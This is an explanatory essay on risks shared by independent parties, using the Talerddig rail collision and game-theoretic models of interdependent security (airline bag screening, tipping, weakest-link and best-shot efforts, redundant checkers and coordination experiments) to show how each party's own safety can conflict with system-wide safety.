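# Shared risk with separate owners: when each party's own safety conflicts with the safety of the whole

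## What it means to own a risk, and what global risk is

A shared risk is one that several independent parties can each raise or lower but none controls alone. A party can be a person, firm, agency or state, as long as it makes its own decisions about risk. Railways, banking sectors and computer networks all face shared risks, as do neighbouring states that could spread an epidemic to one another. Each party usually manages the danger to itself, while another body, called the guardian, is responsible for keeping the risk of the whole system from rising, or at least within a limit. The guardian may be a regulator, a central bank or a treaty organisation.

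The two jobs can conflict. A firm may choose precautions that make financial sense for itself and still leave the system less safe than it could have been, sometimes without saving anyone money. Economists have studied the problem in accident law, computer security and banking, and safety engineers face it wherever one company's equipment has to work with another's. Both groups can describe it using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Global risk means the risk to the whole system, whether that system is one railway or the world.

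### Who owns a risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The wording dates from ISO Guide 73, a 2009 vocabulary, and IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces it in a drilling-industry glossary. Under this definition, a safety manager who will lose their job if a bridge falls down but has no authority to order repairs does not own the risk. Neither does a contractor who has the authority to strengthen the bridge but is accountable to nobody, so if they are the only two candidates, the risk has no owner.

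Not everyone uses the word this way. eSSIF-Lab's *Risk Owner*, part of the glossary of a European digital-identity project, defines the owner as whoever owns the objective that the risk threatens. That party remains the owner even after handing management of the risk to someone else. Young, Symons and Jones (2015), in *Whose risk is it anyway?*, reviewed who owns the risk of natural hazards in Australia and found that "risk owner" had two main meanings, the owner of the asset and the manager of the risk. They also found that people were unclear about who governs what, particularly where there were several owners.

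Most of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish four roles: causing a risk, bearing it, being able to reduce it, and answering for it. A farmer with no neighbours who stores fuel carelessly fills all four, whereas on a railway they are spread among different parties.

### A risk at the join

In Britain, Network Rail owns the railway track and employs the signallers, while separate companies run the trains. Transport for Wales Rail runs the trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales and leases them from a third company, Angel Trains. On the evening of 21 October 2024, a westbound train on these lines failed to stop in a passing loop near Talerddig, slid about 1,080 metres past its stopping point and collided head-on with an eastbound train. One passenger died and four people were seriously injured. In the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 08/2026* (2026), the chief inspector called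 it the first fatal train-to-train collision in more than 25 years.

*Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), the full report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), shows who bore the risk, who could have reduced it and what caused it. Passengers and crew bore the risk of physical harm, and the companies bore the risk of damage to trains and track. Network Rail could have reduced the risk by keeping more track clear beyond the stopping point, Transport for Wales by testing its equipment more thoroughly, and Angel Trains by improving the design. No single party can be named as the cause, because the rail was slippery, the train approached too fast for the available grip, and it dropped no sand on the rail. British law makes each company responsible for the risks of its own operations and requires the companies to cooperate on the safety of the system.

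The case is useful because the signalling came to depend much more than before on the trains' sanders. Since 2011 the Cambrian lines have had in-cab signalling, in which a computer on the train monitors its speed and applies the brakes if it is going too fast to stop in time. Because of that constant supervision, the project got permission to leave only 81 metres of protected track beyond the stopping point at Talerddig, instead of the normal 180. The engineers' safety argument assumed that trains would brake at a predictable rate. But a class 158, the type of train in the accident, cannot reliably brake at that rate on an ordinary damp autumn rail unless it blows sand under its wheels.

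The automatic sander on the leading vehicle did not work that night, probably because of electrical faults. Staff had tested it the day before by pressing a button, and sand had come out, but the button used a separate circuit that bypassed the faults. The driver did not use the emergency sander. RAIB's simulations indicated that the accident would not have happened if the automatic sander had worked.

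Each document's scope was defensible. The braking standards covered only "normal" grip. The standard on trains overrunning their stopping points also excluded low grip, and its guidance note named sanding among the better remedies. Together, the documents left the sanders to deal with low grip, but RAIB found no evidence that anyone who installed the signalling, managed the line or ran the trains had recognised how much more now depended on the sanders. This is an interface risk, which arises where one party's part of a system meets another's. The Australian Department of Finance's *Element 6* notes that a shared risk "may have no naturally apparent owner".

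RAIB does not assign blame, and it grades this mismatch as only a "possible" underlying factor. The companies also had legal duties that, on a generous reading, covered the interface between them. But a company cannot exercise authority over a dependence that nobody has noticed, and even a company that looked for it might not have had the data. Transport for Wales lacked the software to read the recorder that logs the signalling system's interventions. On one train, RAIB counted 17 automatic brake interventions in 21 days, far more than the operator knew of.

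### Own risk and global risk

Some notation makes the rest easier to state. Party $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, for instance how thoroughly to test its sanders, and $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the list of everybody's actions. The own risk of party $i$, written $r_i(a)$, is the expected loss that falls on it: every possible loss times its probability, added up. Note that $r_i$ depends on the whole list $a$ and not just on $a_i$. Global risk, $R(a)$, is the expected harm to the whole system, including harm to outsiders and the extra harm when several parties fail together. (ISO's own definition of risk is broader, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* records, and it takes in good surprises as well as bad. Expected loss is narrower, but one can do sums with it.)

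$R$ is usually not the sum of the $r_i$, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that in a given year the rail is slippery with probability 1/10 and the sander is broken with probability 1/10, independently. A collision happens only if both are true, so its probability is 1/100. The collision does £5 million of damage to the train, which the operator bears, and £2 million of damage to the track, which the track owner bears. It also does £20 million of harm to passengers, which nobody compensates. The operator pays a further £3 million fine to the Treasury.

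The operator's own risk is then 1% of £8 million, or £80,000, and the track owner's is £20,000, for a total of £100,000. Global risk is 1% of the £27 million of real harm, or £270,000. The £100,000 total leaves out the harm to passengers but includes the fine, which only transfers money. It could also count the same loss twice, if the operator expects to recover the £5 million for the wreck from the track owner and both enter the full amount in their risk registers.

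Separate assessments can also miss joint failure, when several parties fail at the same time. Almost no harm comes from a dead sander on a dry rail, or from a slippery rail under a train with good sanders. An operator that assesses its sanders assuming a decent rail will therefore find almost no risk, and so will a track owner that assumes working sanders. The two assessments add up to almost nothing, and they omit the £270,000 of expected harm from both failures happening together. Strictly speaking, this is a mistake in estimating $r_i$, which by definition takes account of what everybody else does, but it is a natural mistake for a company that can see only its own half.

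The law partly determines who counts as an outsider. The targets in the European Union's main railway safety law, *Directive (EU) 2016/798 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), take account of risks to passengers, staff, people at level crossings, trespassers and society at large. In *Evaluating the Impact of Digital Interventions into Social Systems*, Clarke (2022) uses the word "usees" for people who take no part in a system but are affected by it.

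### Externality and equilibrium

An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others for which the party neither pays nor receives payment. For example, suppose the track owner and the operator each choose between basic and thorough care. For simplicity, assume that all the harm falls on these two companies, so $R = r_1+r_2$ in this example. If both take basic care, each company's own risk is 6. Thorough care by either company costs that company 3 and lowers each company's own risk by 2. The table shows each company's total bill, which is its precaution cost plus its own risk, with the track owner's figure first.

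| | Operator: basic | Operator: thorough |
|---|---|---|
| **Track owner: basic** | 6, 6 | 4, 7 |
| **Track owner: thorough** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

If the operator takes basic care, the track owner pays 6 for basic care and 7 for thorough care. If the operator takes thorough care, the track owner pays 4 for basic care and 5 for thorough care. Basic care is cheaper for the track owner in both cases and, by symmetry, for the operator too. So both take basic care, and each pays 6. This is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

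Both companies would be better off in the opposite corner, paying 5 each, and global risk there would be 4 instead of 12. They don't get there because a company that buys thorough care spends 3 to remove 4 units of risk, but only 2 of those units are its own. The other 2 are an externality, because they reduce the other company's risk.

### What a guardian might be trying to do

"Keep global risk down" is ambiguous. A guardian might try to minimize the total of harm plus precaution cost, or it might enforce a fixed ceiling on global risk regardless of cost. Or it might apply a no-increase rule, which permits an activity only if risk does not rise above its level in some baseline state of affairs.

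These aims can lead to different choices. Suppose the risks are the same as in the railway table, but both companies have been thorough until now and the cost of thorough care has risen from 3 to 5.

| Care taken | Global risk | Precaution cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both thorough (today) | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| One thorough | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Neither thorough | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A guardian that wants the lowest total should let both companies drop to basic care, even though global risk then triples. With a ceiling of 8, at least one company has to stay thorough, and the total is lowest if exactly one does. A no-increase rule with today as the baseline requires both to carry on as before, which gives the highest total of the three. None of these results is an error. Minimizing the total means accepting extra harm whenever avoiding it costs more than the harm itself. A ceiling is only as justified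 as the reasons for choosing that number, and a no-increase rule takes the baseline as its limit, whether that baseline was good or bad.

Laws in practice combine these aims. The European Union's directive requires member states to ensure that railway safety is "generally maintained and, where reasonably practicable, continuously improved", which roughly means that risk must not rise and should fall where practicable. The directive also provides for minimum safety levels for the system as a whole, which set a ceiling on risk. The words "reasonably practicable" allow cost to be considered too. A regulator applying all of these provisions has some freedom to decide which aim to pursue.

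### The argument for conflict

The railway table is an instance of a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. Each party minimises its own risk, together with what it spends on precautions.
2. Its choice changes the risk that falls on others.
3. Nobody charges it for the risk it adds elsewhere or credits it for the risk it removes.
4. The parties have no agreement that anyone could enforce.

The parties may therefore settle into an equilibrium in which harm plus the cost of precautions is higher than under another set of choices open to them.

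Informed testimony, at least, supports the premise about self-interest. Clarke argues that most assessment methods inside organisations put the organisation's own interests first and treat everybody else's as constraints, which count mainly when those people are powerful enough to upset the plan. Clarke also argues that broader assessments conflict with directors' legal duty to serve shareholders. Clarke allows for exceptions, such as public agencies with a social mission, and describes the argument as almost entirely theoretical.

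Talerddig supports the premise that one party's choices alter another's risk, but not the rest of the argument. The companies there seem to have missed the dependence between signalling and sanders, rather than seen it and declined to pay to address it. Better information can correct an oversight, but it would not help the companies in the table, who already know every number in it.

The conclusion also needs the word "may" because the conflict depends on the price of care. In the table, thorough care is worth 2 to the company that buys it and 4 to the two companies together. At a price below 2, each company buys it unprompted, although all four premises still hold. At a price above 4, neither company buys it, and by the lowest-total standard neither should. The conflict exists only for prices between 2 and 4. How wide that range is in a real industry is an empirical question that the argument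 alone can't settle.

The premise about charges and credits fails when interests are fully aligned. If any change in total harm changes each party's bill by the same amount, a party that minimises its own bill also minimises the harm and cost of the whole. A company that owned both track and trains would have aligned interests over damage to them, but not over harm to passengers unless it had to pay for that too. A bargain between the companies would instead supply the missing agreement.

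The British government wants something like this. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill*, which went to the House of Commons in November 2025 and reached the Lords in June 2026, would bring track and train together under one public body, Great British Railways. In the speech *Rail reform and Great British Railways*, the minister described the present organisations as "all incentivised to look inward and outsource blame". The minister was making the case for the government's own bill, and was talking about service to passengers more than collisions. A merger also doesn't change the physical interface between track and train, and different people will still look after the rails and the sanders, though they will have a common boss.

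### Giving the interface an owner

Without a merger, one can try to make one party responsible for the interface between the companies. A risk-assessment regulation from the European Union (2013) does this for changes to the railway. The party that wants the change, called the proposer, must coordinate the management of shared risks at the interfaces. If a company needs a safety measure it cannot carry out itself, it transfers the hazard to another company, with that company's agreement. If they can't agree, the proposer must find a solution. The proposer may not give anyone a duty outside its own domain of control. This follows the ISO definition quite closely, since accountability goes to whoever already has the authority. *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), from the EU's railway agency, ERA, adds that every change, however minor, requires a check on whether the new or altered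 element fits with the rest of the system.

Builders use contracts to divide responsibility for shared risks. According to the Australian Department of Finance, Western Sydney Airport had up to six principal contractors on site at once, so the airport company mapped every interface and its risks, and had "interface deeds" drawn up to set out what the parties in each pair owed each other.

While the above helps with known interface risks, *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) offers a way to look for unknown ones. McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, and their main example is a self-navigating ferry. They first tried to write a single safety argument for the whole vessel, but it grew too large and had too many dependencies, and the responsibilities lay with several parties "not necessarily interested in disclosing all details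 to each other". So they borrowed a method from software engineering in which each component gets a contract.

A contract in this sense is a pair $(A,G)$, where $G$ is a guarantee about how the component behaves and $A$ is a list of assumptions about everything around it. The component satisfies the contract if $G$ holds whenever all of $A$ holds. On the ferry, the component that plans the vessel's motion guarantees a safe distance from obstacles, assuming, among other things, that it receives data on every obstacle. Another component, which monitors the surroundings, guarantees to supply that data. The claim that the second component's guarantee makes the first one's assumption true is called a refinement. McGeorge and Glomsrud allocate refinements to the system that contains the components. Whoever is responsible for the ferry as a whole therefore has to argue that each refinement holds,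 and so owns the interface between the components.

Assessors then have to ask whether a component could break its guarantee even though all its assumptions are true, and whether an assumption could be false even though the guarantee meant to support it is true.

At Talerddig, the question about assumptions is whether the train could meet its guarantee while the signalling's assumption was false. The signalling guaranteed that no train would run beyond the short protected stretch, assuming that trains brake at a predictable rate. The train guaranteed braking at that rate given normal grip, which a class 158 needs working sanders to achieve in October. The train could therefore meet its guarantee while the signalling's assumption was false on any damp evening when a sander was not working. This is easier to see in hindsight, but RAIB reached a similar view, that aligning the two safety models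 would have revealed how critical the sanders were and possibly led to better maintenance.

The method can also include outsiders. Driverless taxis have got in the way of emergency services, and a taxi company will miss that risk if it considers only its passengers and nearby road users. In the contract scheme, the city's transport system imposes a constraint, such as keeping out of emergency lanes, and the taxi must guarantee that it will comply.

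McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge some of the limits of their approach. Knowing that a list of assumptions is complete requires strong knowledge of the technology, which emerges only from assuring the whole system. An assumption that nobody has thought to write down goes unnoticed. Their evidence is experience from a development project, with no comparison of accidents before and after. When a refinement turns out to be invalid, the parties must negotiate whether to improve the component or relax the assumption that relies on it, which probably means changing something elsewhere. If better sander tests cost the operator 3 and save it 2, the operator will push for another party to make a change instead.

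## Too little protection when part of the benefit goes to others

In the railway table, thorough care saved each company 2 whatever the other company did. But for many shared risks, what a party gains from its own precautions depends on whether the others take theirs. The parties can then go without protection even though each would buy it if it trusted the others to do the same. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) introduced the standard model, and its main example is airlines deciding whether to screen bags for bombs.

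### Two airlines

When passengers change planes, their bags often pass from one airline to another. The model assumes there is no time to screen transferred bags again, and when Kunreuther and Heal wrote, El Al was the only airline that rescreened them. A bomb can therefore reach a plane through the airline's own check-in desks or another airline's. According to Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, a sequel with the same main title, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 began its journey with a different airline in Malta, where security was minimal. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at Heathrow, but nobody inspected it at either airport because the staff assumed somebody in Malta had.

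Suppose there are two airlines. If an airline doesn't screen bags, then on each trip it has a probability $p$ of accepting a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability $q$ of accepting one that explodes on the other airline's plane after a transfer. An explosion costs the plane's owner $L$. Screening costs $c$ per trip and catches every bomb checked in at the airline's own desks, but none in transferred bags. A second bomb on the same plane does no further damage.

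An airline that screens pays $c$, plus an expected loss of $qL$ if the other airline doesn't screen. An airline that doesn't screen has an expected loss of $pL$ from bombs in its own bags, plus $(1-p)qL$ if the other doesn't screen either. The factor $1-p$ appears because a transferred bomb only matters if a bomb in the airline's own bags hasn't already destroyed the plane. Kunreuther and Heal work through an example with $p=0.2$, $q=0.1$, $L=1000$ and $c=185$. These probabilities are far too high for terrorism, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The table shows each airline's expected cost per trip, with airline 1's figure first.

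| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **Airline 1 doesn't** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If airline 2 screens, screening saves airline 1 an expected 200, more than its cost of 185. If airline 2 doesn't screen, airline 1 expects to lose 280 without screening and 100 with it, so screening saves only 180 and isn't worth buying. The difference of 20 is $pqL$. On 2% of trips there would be a bomb from each source, and airline 1 couldn't save its plane by screening only its own bags.

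So there are two Nash equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does. Each airline pays 185 in the first and 280 in the second, but an airline that screens alone pays 285. The second equilibrium depends on the assumption that a plane can blow up only once. If a second bomb did as much damage as the first, screening would be worth 200 whatever the other airline did, and there would be only one equilibrium, as in the railway table.

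In general there are two equilibria when $pL(1-q) < c < pL$. (One sentence in Kunreuther and Heal's paper prints this backwards, as $pL<c<pL(1-q)$, which no cost can satisfy, but the range is correct elsewhere in the paper.) Outside that range there is only one equilibrium, but it is not always a good one, as varying $c$ with the other numbers fixed shows.

| Cost of screening | What the airlines do | Cheapest for the two together |
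|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | Both screen |
| 180 to 200 | Both or neither, depending on what each expects | Both screen |
| 200 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens |

The right-hand column changes at 280 because each airline loses 280 when neither screens. An airline that starts screening also saves the other airline 100 if that airline screens and 80 if it doesn't, but receives nothing in return.

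A guardian faces different tasks in the two middle rows. Between 180 and 200, the airlines have a coordination problem. Each wants to screen as long as the other does, so a rule requiring both to screen needs little enforcement once each expects the other to comply. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could achieve the same, for instance by having its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. Between 200 and 280, the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of situation shown in the railway table. If screening costs 240, an airline whose rival screens can save 40 by quietly stopping, so the guardian has to keep inspecting. Charging airlines for the damage they pass on could also change their choice, at least if investigators could trace the bomb.

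All of this counts only the airlines' own losses. If a crash also does harm that no airline pays for, screening may be worthwhile even if it costs more than 280.

### More parties

With $n$ airlines, Kunreuther and Heal assume that a transferred bomb is equally likely to go to any of the other $n-1$. An airline that screens while nobody else does then receives a bomb from any given airline with probability $q/(n-1)$. It escapes all of them with probability $(1-q/(n-1))^{n-1}$, so its expected loss to the others' bags is

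$$X(n,0)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{q}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}\right]L,$$

which tends to $(1-e^{-q})L$ as $n$ grows. Screening is worthwhile for a lone airline if $c<p\,[L-X(n,0)]$. In the example, the threshold is 180 with two airlines, 180.9 with ten, and just under 181 in the limit. More airlines mean more sources of danger, but each one sends a smaller share of its bombs to any particular victim, and the two effects nearly cancel.

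Even if $q$ were 1, $X$ would tend to 63% of $L$, and screening would keep 37% of the value it has for an isolated airline. (The summary by Heal and Kunreuther, in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, gives 63% as the value that remains, which seems to be a slip.)

Computer viruses are worse because a virus that infects one machine can still spread to others. If each unprotected machine infects every other with probability $q$, then $X(n,0)=[1-(1-q)^{n-1}]L$, which tends to $L$ as $n$ grows. With the same $p$, $q$ and $L$ as before, protecting one machine on an otherwise unprotected network is worth 180 when there are two machines, 77 when there are ten and about 1 when there are fifty. If every other machine is protected, it is worth 200 regardless of the number of machines. As the network grows, the range of costs with two equilibria therefore expands to almost everything below 200.

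Fires in blocks of flats lie in between. The insurance agent for Heal's building said that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below. If so, fires in only a limited number of neighbouring flats threaten any one flat, however tall the tower is.

### Tipping the others

Where there are two equilibria, a guardian may not need to persuade everybody. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 0.1 chance of loading a bomb that explodes on their own plane, and a 0.1 chance of sending one to each of the others. For airline 3, these chances are 0.2 and 0.3. $L$ is again 1000. Screening costs 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

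If nobody else screens, screening is worth $100\times0.9\times0.7=63$ to airline 1, because it helps only when neither of the other two has sent a bomb. That is less than 85, so airline 1 doesn't screen, and neither does airline 2. For airline 3, screening is worth $200\times0.9\times0.9=162$, which is less than 200, so it doesn't screen either.

Now suppose that a regulator forces airline 3 to screen. The value of screening to airlines 1 and 2 rises to $100\times0.9=90$ each, which is more than the cost of 85, so both start to screen voluntarily. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 for each of these two and from 352 to 200 for airline 3, so airline 3 gains even though it was forced to screen. Thomas Schelling called this kind of process tipping. It can also happen in a cascade. If airline 2's screening cost is 95, forcing airline 3 to screen leads only airline 1 to join at first. Once both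 screen, the value of screening to airline 2 rises to 100, so it joins them.

Heal and Kunreuther call a group of parties a critical coalition if its switch to protection makes everybody else switch. To get the coalition to go first, a guardian must pay each member the difference between the cost of protection and what protection is worth to that member when nobody else has it. This difference is 38 for airline 3. Paying all three airlines on the same terms would cost 82.

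They also claim that the smallest critical coalition is always the cheapest. This holds in their example, since the alternative is to pay airlines 1 and 2 a total of 44. But their proof shows only that every member of the cheapest coalition is needed, and the stronger claim can fail if the numbers change slightly. Suppose screening costs 75 for airlines 1 and 2 and 199 for airline 3. Airline 3 can still tip the others alone, at a price of 37, but airlines 1 and 2 can together tip airline 3 for 12 each, or 24 in total. A guardian should therefore compare prices and not just look for the smallest group.

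Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, simulated tipping among airlines using 35,362 flight reservations made on 26 August 2002 with 122 carriers. They used passengers' transfers as a stand-in for transfers of bags. In the simulation, the small carriers all came to invest fully in screening, while the dozen or so largest invested nothing because they receive so many bags from other carriers. When Kearns and Ortiz forced the three largest to invest, all the rest did too.

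The simulation used a real network with assumed risks and costs. Kearns and Ortiz gave every carrier a 1% risk from its own bags and set the cost of screening at 0.9% of the loss from an explosion. With those numbers, a carrier screens whenever its risk from transferred bags is below 10%, so a modest change at other carriers can lead it to start screening. Had they set the cost above 1%, no carrier would have screened voluntarily, whatever the others did. The simulation shows that a few hubs can tip a network of this shape, but not whether the actual airlines of 2002 were near a tipping point.

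Tipping also requires that one party's protection makes protection more attractive to others. A perfect vaccine makes it less attractive. Suppose two people each have a 0.2 chance of catching a disease from the environment and a 0.1 chance of catching it from the other, and that illness costs 1000. Vaccination is worth 280 to a person whose neighbour is unvaccinated, but only 200 to one whose neighbour is vaccinated. If the vaccine costs between 200 and 280, exactly one of them gets vaccinated, so persuading one person gives the other a reason not to do it. There is still too little protection at prices between 280 and 360, where neither person buys the vaccine although the two together would be better off if one did.

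### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether other people's efforts encourage or discourage one's own depends on how the efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three cases, using city walls as an example. In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the builders thicken the same wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest effort, because the enemy climbs over at the lowest point. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

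In an invented example, firms A and B run a shared computer system that fails with probability $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the effective effort. Failure costs A 9 and B 16, and a unit of effort costs either firm 1. If A had to protect the system alone, its total bill $9/(1+e)+e$ would be lowest at 2 units of effort. B, if alone, would choose 3 units. Together the firms stand to lose 25, so if one firm's work is enough to protect the system, the best effort for the two combined is 4 units.

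When safety depends on **total effort**, B supplies 3 units and A supplies nothing, because once B's 3 units are in place, another unit would save A less than it costs. A is a free rider, a party that enjoys protection it doesn't help to provide. The system fails with probability 25%, but 4 units would reduce this to 20%. Varian shows that in general the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another party could do it more cheaply. For example, if A could supply effort for 0.8 a unit, B would still do everything. A guardian should look for the party with the lowest cost of effort, which may be the one currently doing nothing.

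**Weakest link.** Neither firm gains from doing more than the other, and A won't go above 2, so any equal pair of efforts from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium. The probability of failure is 100% when both efforts are 0 and 33% when both are 2. The best result for the two firms together is about 2.5 units each, which lowers the probability to 28%. Neither firm free rides, but the one with the least to gain relative to its cost limits the protection of both. The guardian should try to raise A's effort, since extra effort by B alone is wasted. If the firms were identical, the best equilibrium would also be the best outcome for the whole, and the guardian would only have to get both firms to choose it.

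The **best-shot** case has more than one equilibrium. Varian describes the one in which B does everything, as in the total-effort case. In another, A supplies 2 units and B supplies none. B then expects to lose about 5.3, whereas if it took over and supplied 3 units, its effort and expected losses would total 7. Each firm would prefer the other to do the work. A guardian should appoint one firm, preferably the one with the lower cost, and tell the others which one it is.

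The order in which the parties commit also matters. Suppose that in the total-effort case B must choose first and A sees the choice. B can do nothing, knowing that A will then supply 2 units to protect itself. This lowers B's bill from 7 to 5.3 but raises the probability of failure from 25% to 33%. Varian shows that choosing in turn never makes the total-effort case safer. In the weakest-link case it leads to the best of the equilibria, because whoever chooses first knows that the other will match its effort as far as is worthwhile.

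The effect of adding parties depends on how their efforts combine. If safety depends on the total effort of identical parties, adding more of them doesn't change that total, even though the total that would be best for the group rises. In a weakest-link system where the parties' costs differ, each newcomer might be less willing to make an effort than anyone already there, so larger systems tend to be less reliable.

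### Adding another checker

Engineers often protect a system through redundancy, using more people or devices than the job needs. If each checker independently misses 10% of errors, two checkers together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. These figures hold only if people check just as carefully when they have colleagues to rely on.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, drops that assumption. An error is present with probability $s$. Each of $n$ checkers chooses a miss rate $m$, and keeping the miss rate down to $m$ costs a checker $c(m)$ in effort. An undetected error costs every checker $B$. When all of them behave alike, each stops at the point where

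$$s\,m^{n-1}B=-c'(m).$$

The left side is the benefit to a checker of missing slightly fewer errors, and the right side is the extra effort needed. With more colleagues, somebody else is more likely to catch an error that one checker misses, so the benefit is smaller and every checker lets more through. The system as a whole becomes safer only if the effort saved by relaxing further falls quickly as each checker's miss rate rises. In Cheng's condition, a 1% rise in the miss rate has to reduce the extra effort on the right side by more than 1%.

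The table illustrates the condition with invented cost functions. Errors are present 10% of the time, and a failure costs each checker 100. Each entry is the probability that an error gets past every checker.

| Cost of effort, $c(m)$ | One checker | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/m-1$ | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| $-\ln m$ | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $-\ln m+5(1-m)$ | 2.0% | 4.3% | 5.0% |

In the top row redundancy helps, but less than it would if two checkers were each as careful as the lone one, since they would then let only 1.0% through. In the middle row a lone checker misses 10% of errors, each of two misses 32%, and each of three misses 46%, which exactly cancels the benefit of adding checkers. In the bottom row extra checkers make things worse. That result depends on the checkers behaving alike. With two checkers there is also an equilibrium in which one works as hard as before and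 the other does nothing, which leaves the risk at 2.0% and wastes the idle checker's salary.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about guards at nuclear plants in 2004, naming shirking as one of three ways that adding guards could reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* supported two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. Cheng's model supports Bunn's caution, since in it the effect of adding guards depends on the shape of a cost function that nobody has measured for guards. A guardian who can check each person's work separately, say by planting test errors, can also reward individual care and weaken the incentive to shirk.

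### What people do in experiments

Experiments suggest that parties in a weakest-link game don't always settle on the best equilibrium, although Varian thought it natural to expect that they would, because they all prefer it. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, and in each round everybody privately chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player's pay rose by 20 cents for every step in the group's lowest effort and fell by 10 cents for every step in the player's own. Each player earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. Any level of effort is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it. By the end, the lowest effort had fallen to 1 in all the groups, but most pairs of players who stayed together reached 7.

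Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, links the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do. High effort is a good choice only if nobody in the group loses confidence, which is reasonable to expect with one partner but not with fifteen.

Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, tested security games in which one player's investment makes all the others safer. When players chose simultaneously, they very often failed to coordinate on investing. They did better when they could move in sequence, in an order set by their own decisions, which fits Varian's result for weakest links. They also invested together more often when each player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat to that player. In the airline example, this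 is the case where $p$ is large compared with $q$ and a player has less reason to worry about the others.

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, examines in more detail how such games go wrong, using 95 participants in groups of seven or five. In the basic game for seven, each player received 30 cents a round and might lose 24 of them. Protection cost 4 cents. It cut a player's chance of loss from 40% to 38% if nobody else had it, and from 28% to 8% if all six others did. Protection was therefore worth about half a cent in the first case and nearly 5 cents in the second, and it was worth more than its price once five others had bought it.

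Across the first fifteen rounds, groups reached either equilibrium only about 3% of the time. Their choices kept shifting instead of settling into the bad equilibrium, as the theory would allow. Players apparently reacted more to bad luck than to one another. Those without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it just after a loss, but no more likely to buy it after a round in which it would have been the better choice.

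Shafran also compared two subsidies. Halving the price for everybody raised the share of players buying protection by about 26 percentage points. The other subsidy partly tested tipping by giving two of seven places free protection, while five people played the rest. Take-up among those five was only 6 to 9 points higher than in the basic game, and the difference may have been chance. This result doesn't count much against the theory of tipping, because five protected players were needed to make protection worthwhile for the others, and two free places fell well short of that critical coalition. Counting the free places, both subsidies bought about 50 instances of protection per dollar.

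Free riding in best-shot games is milder in practice than in theory, at least in large groups. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled such a game in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. *Let George Do It* gives an example in which any one person can report a hazard, but nobody does if everybody believes that someone else will call. Suppose calling costs 1 and an unreported hazard costs each person 4. If everybody behaves alike, calling and staying silent are equally good for each person only when the chance that nobody else calls is 1/4. With two people, each stays silent with probability 1/4, so the hazard goes unreported with probability 1/16. That probability rises to 1/8 with three people and approaches 1/4 in very large groups.

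Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But contrary to the prediction, it also became rarer for nobody to volunteer. They can explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices, since a large group is likely to contain somebody who volunteers anyway. The same randomness would do harm in a weakest-link game, where a large group is likely to contain somebody who slacks.

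With some shared risks, a group averts the loss if its total effort reaches a threshold, and any smaller effort is useless. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

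If every player contributes an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps the other €20 for certain. With a 90% risk, a player who contributes nothing and causes the group to miss the target expects to keep only €4, so contributing is the better choice if the others do their part. At 50%, both options are worth €20. At 10%, contributing nothing leaves an expected €36, so the group does better financially by giving up. Even at 90%, about half the groups failed, according to the summary in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. As with the weakest link, groups failed even though success was both an equilibrium and better for everybody.

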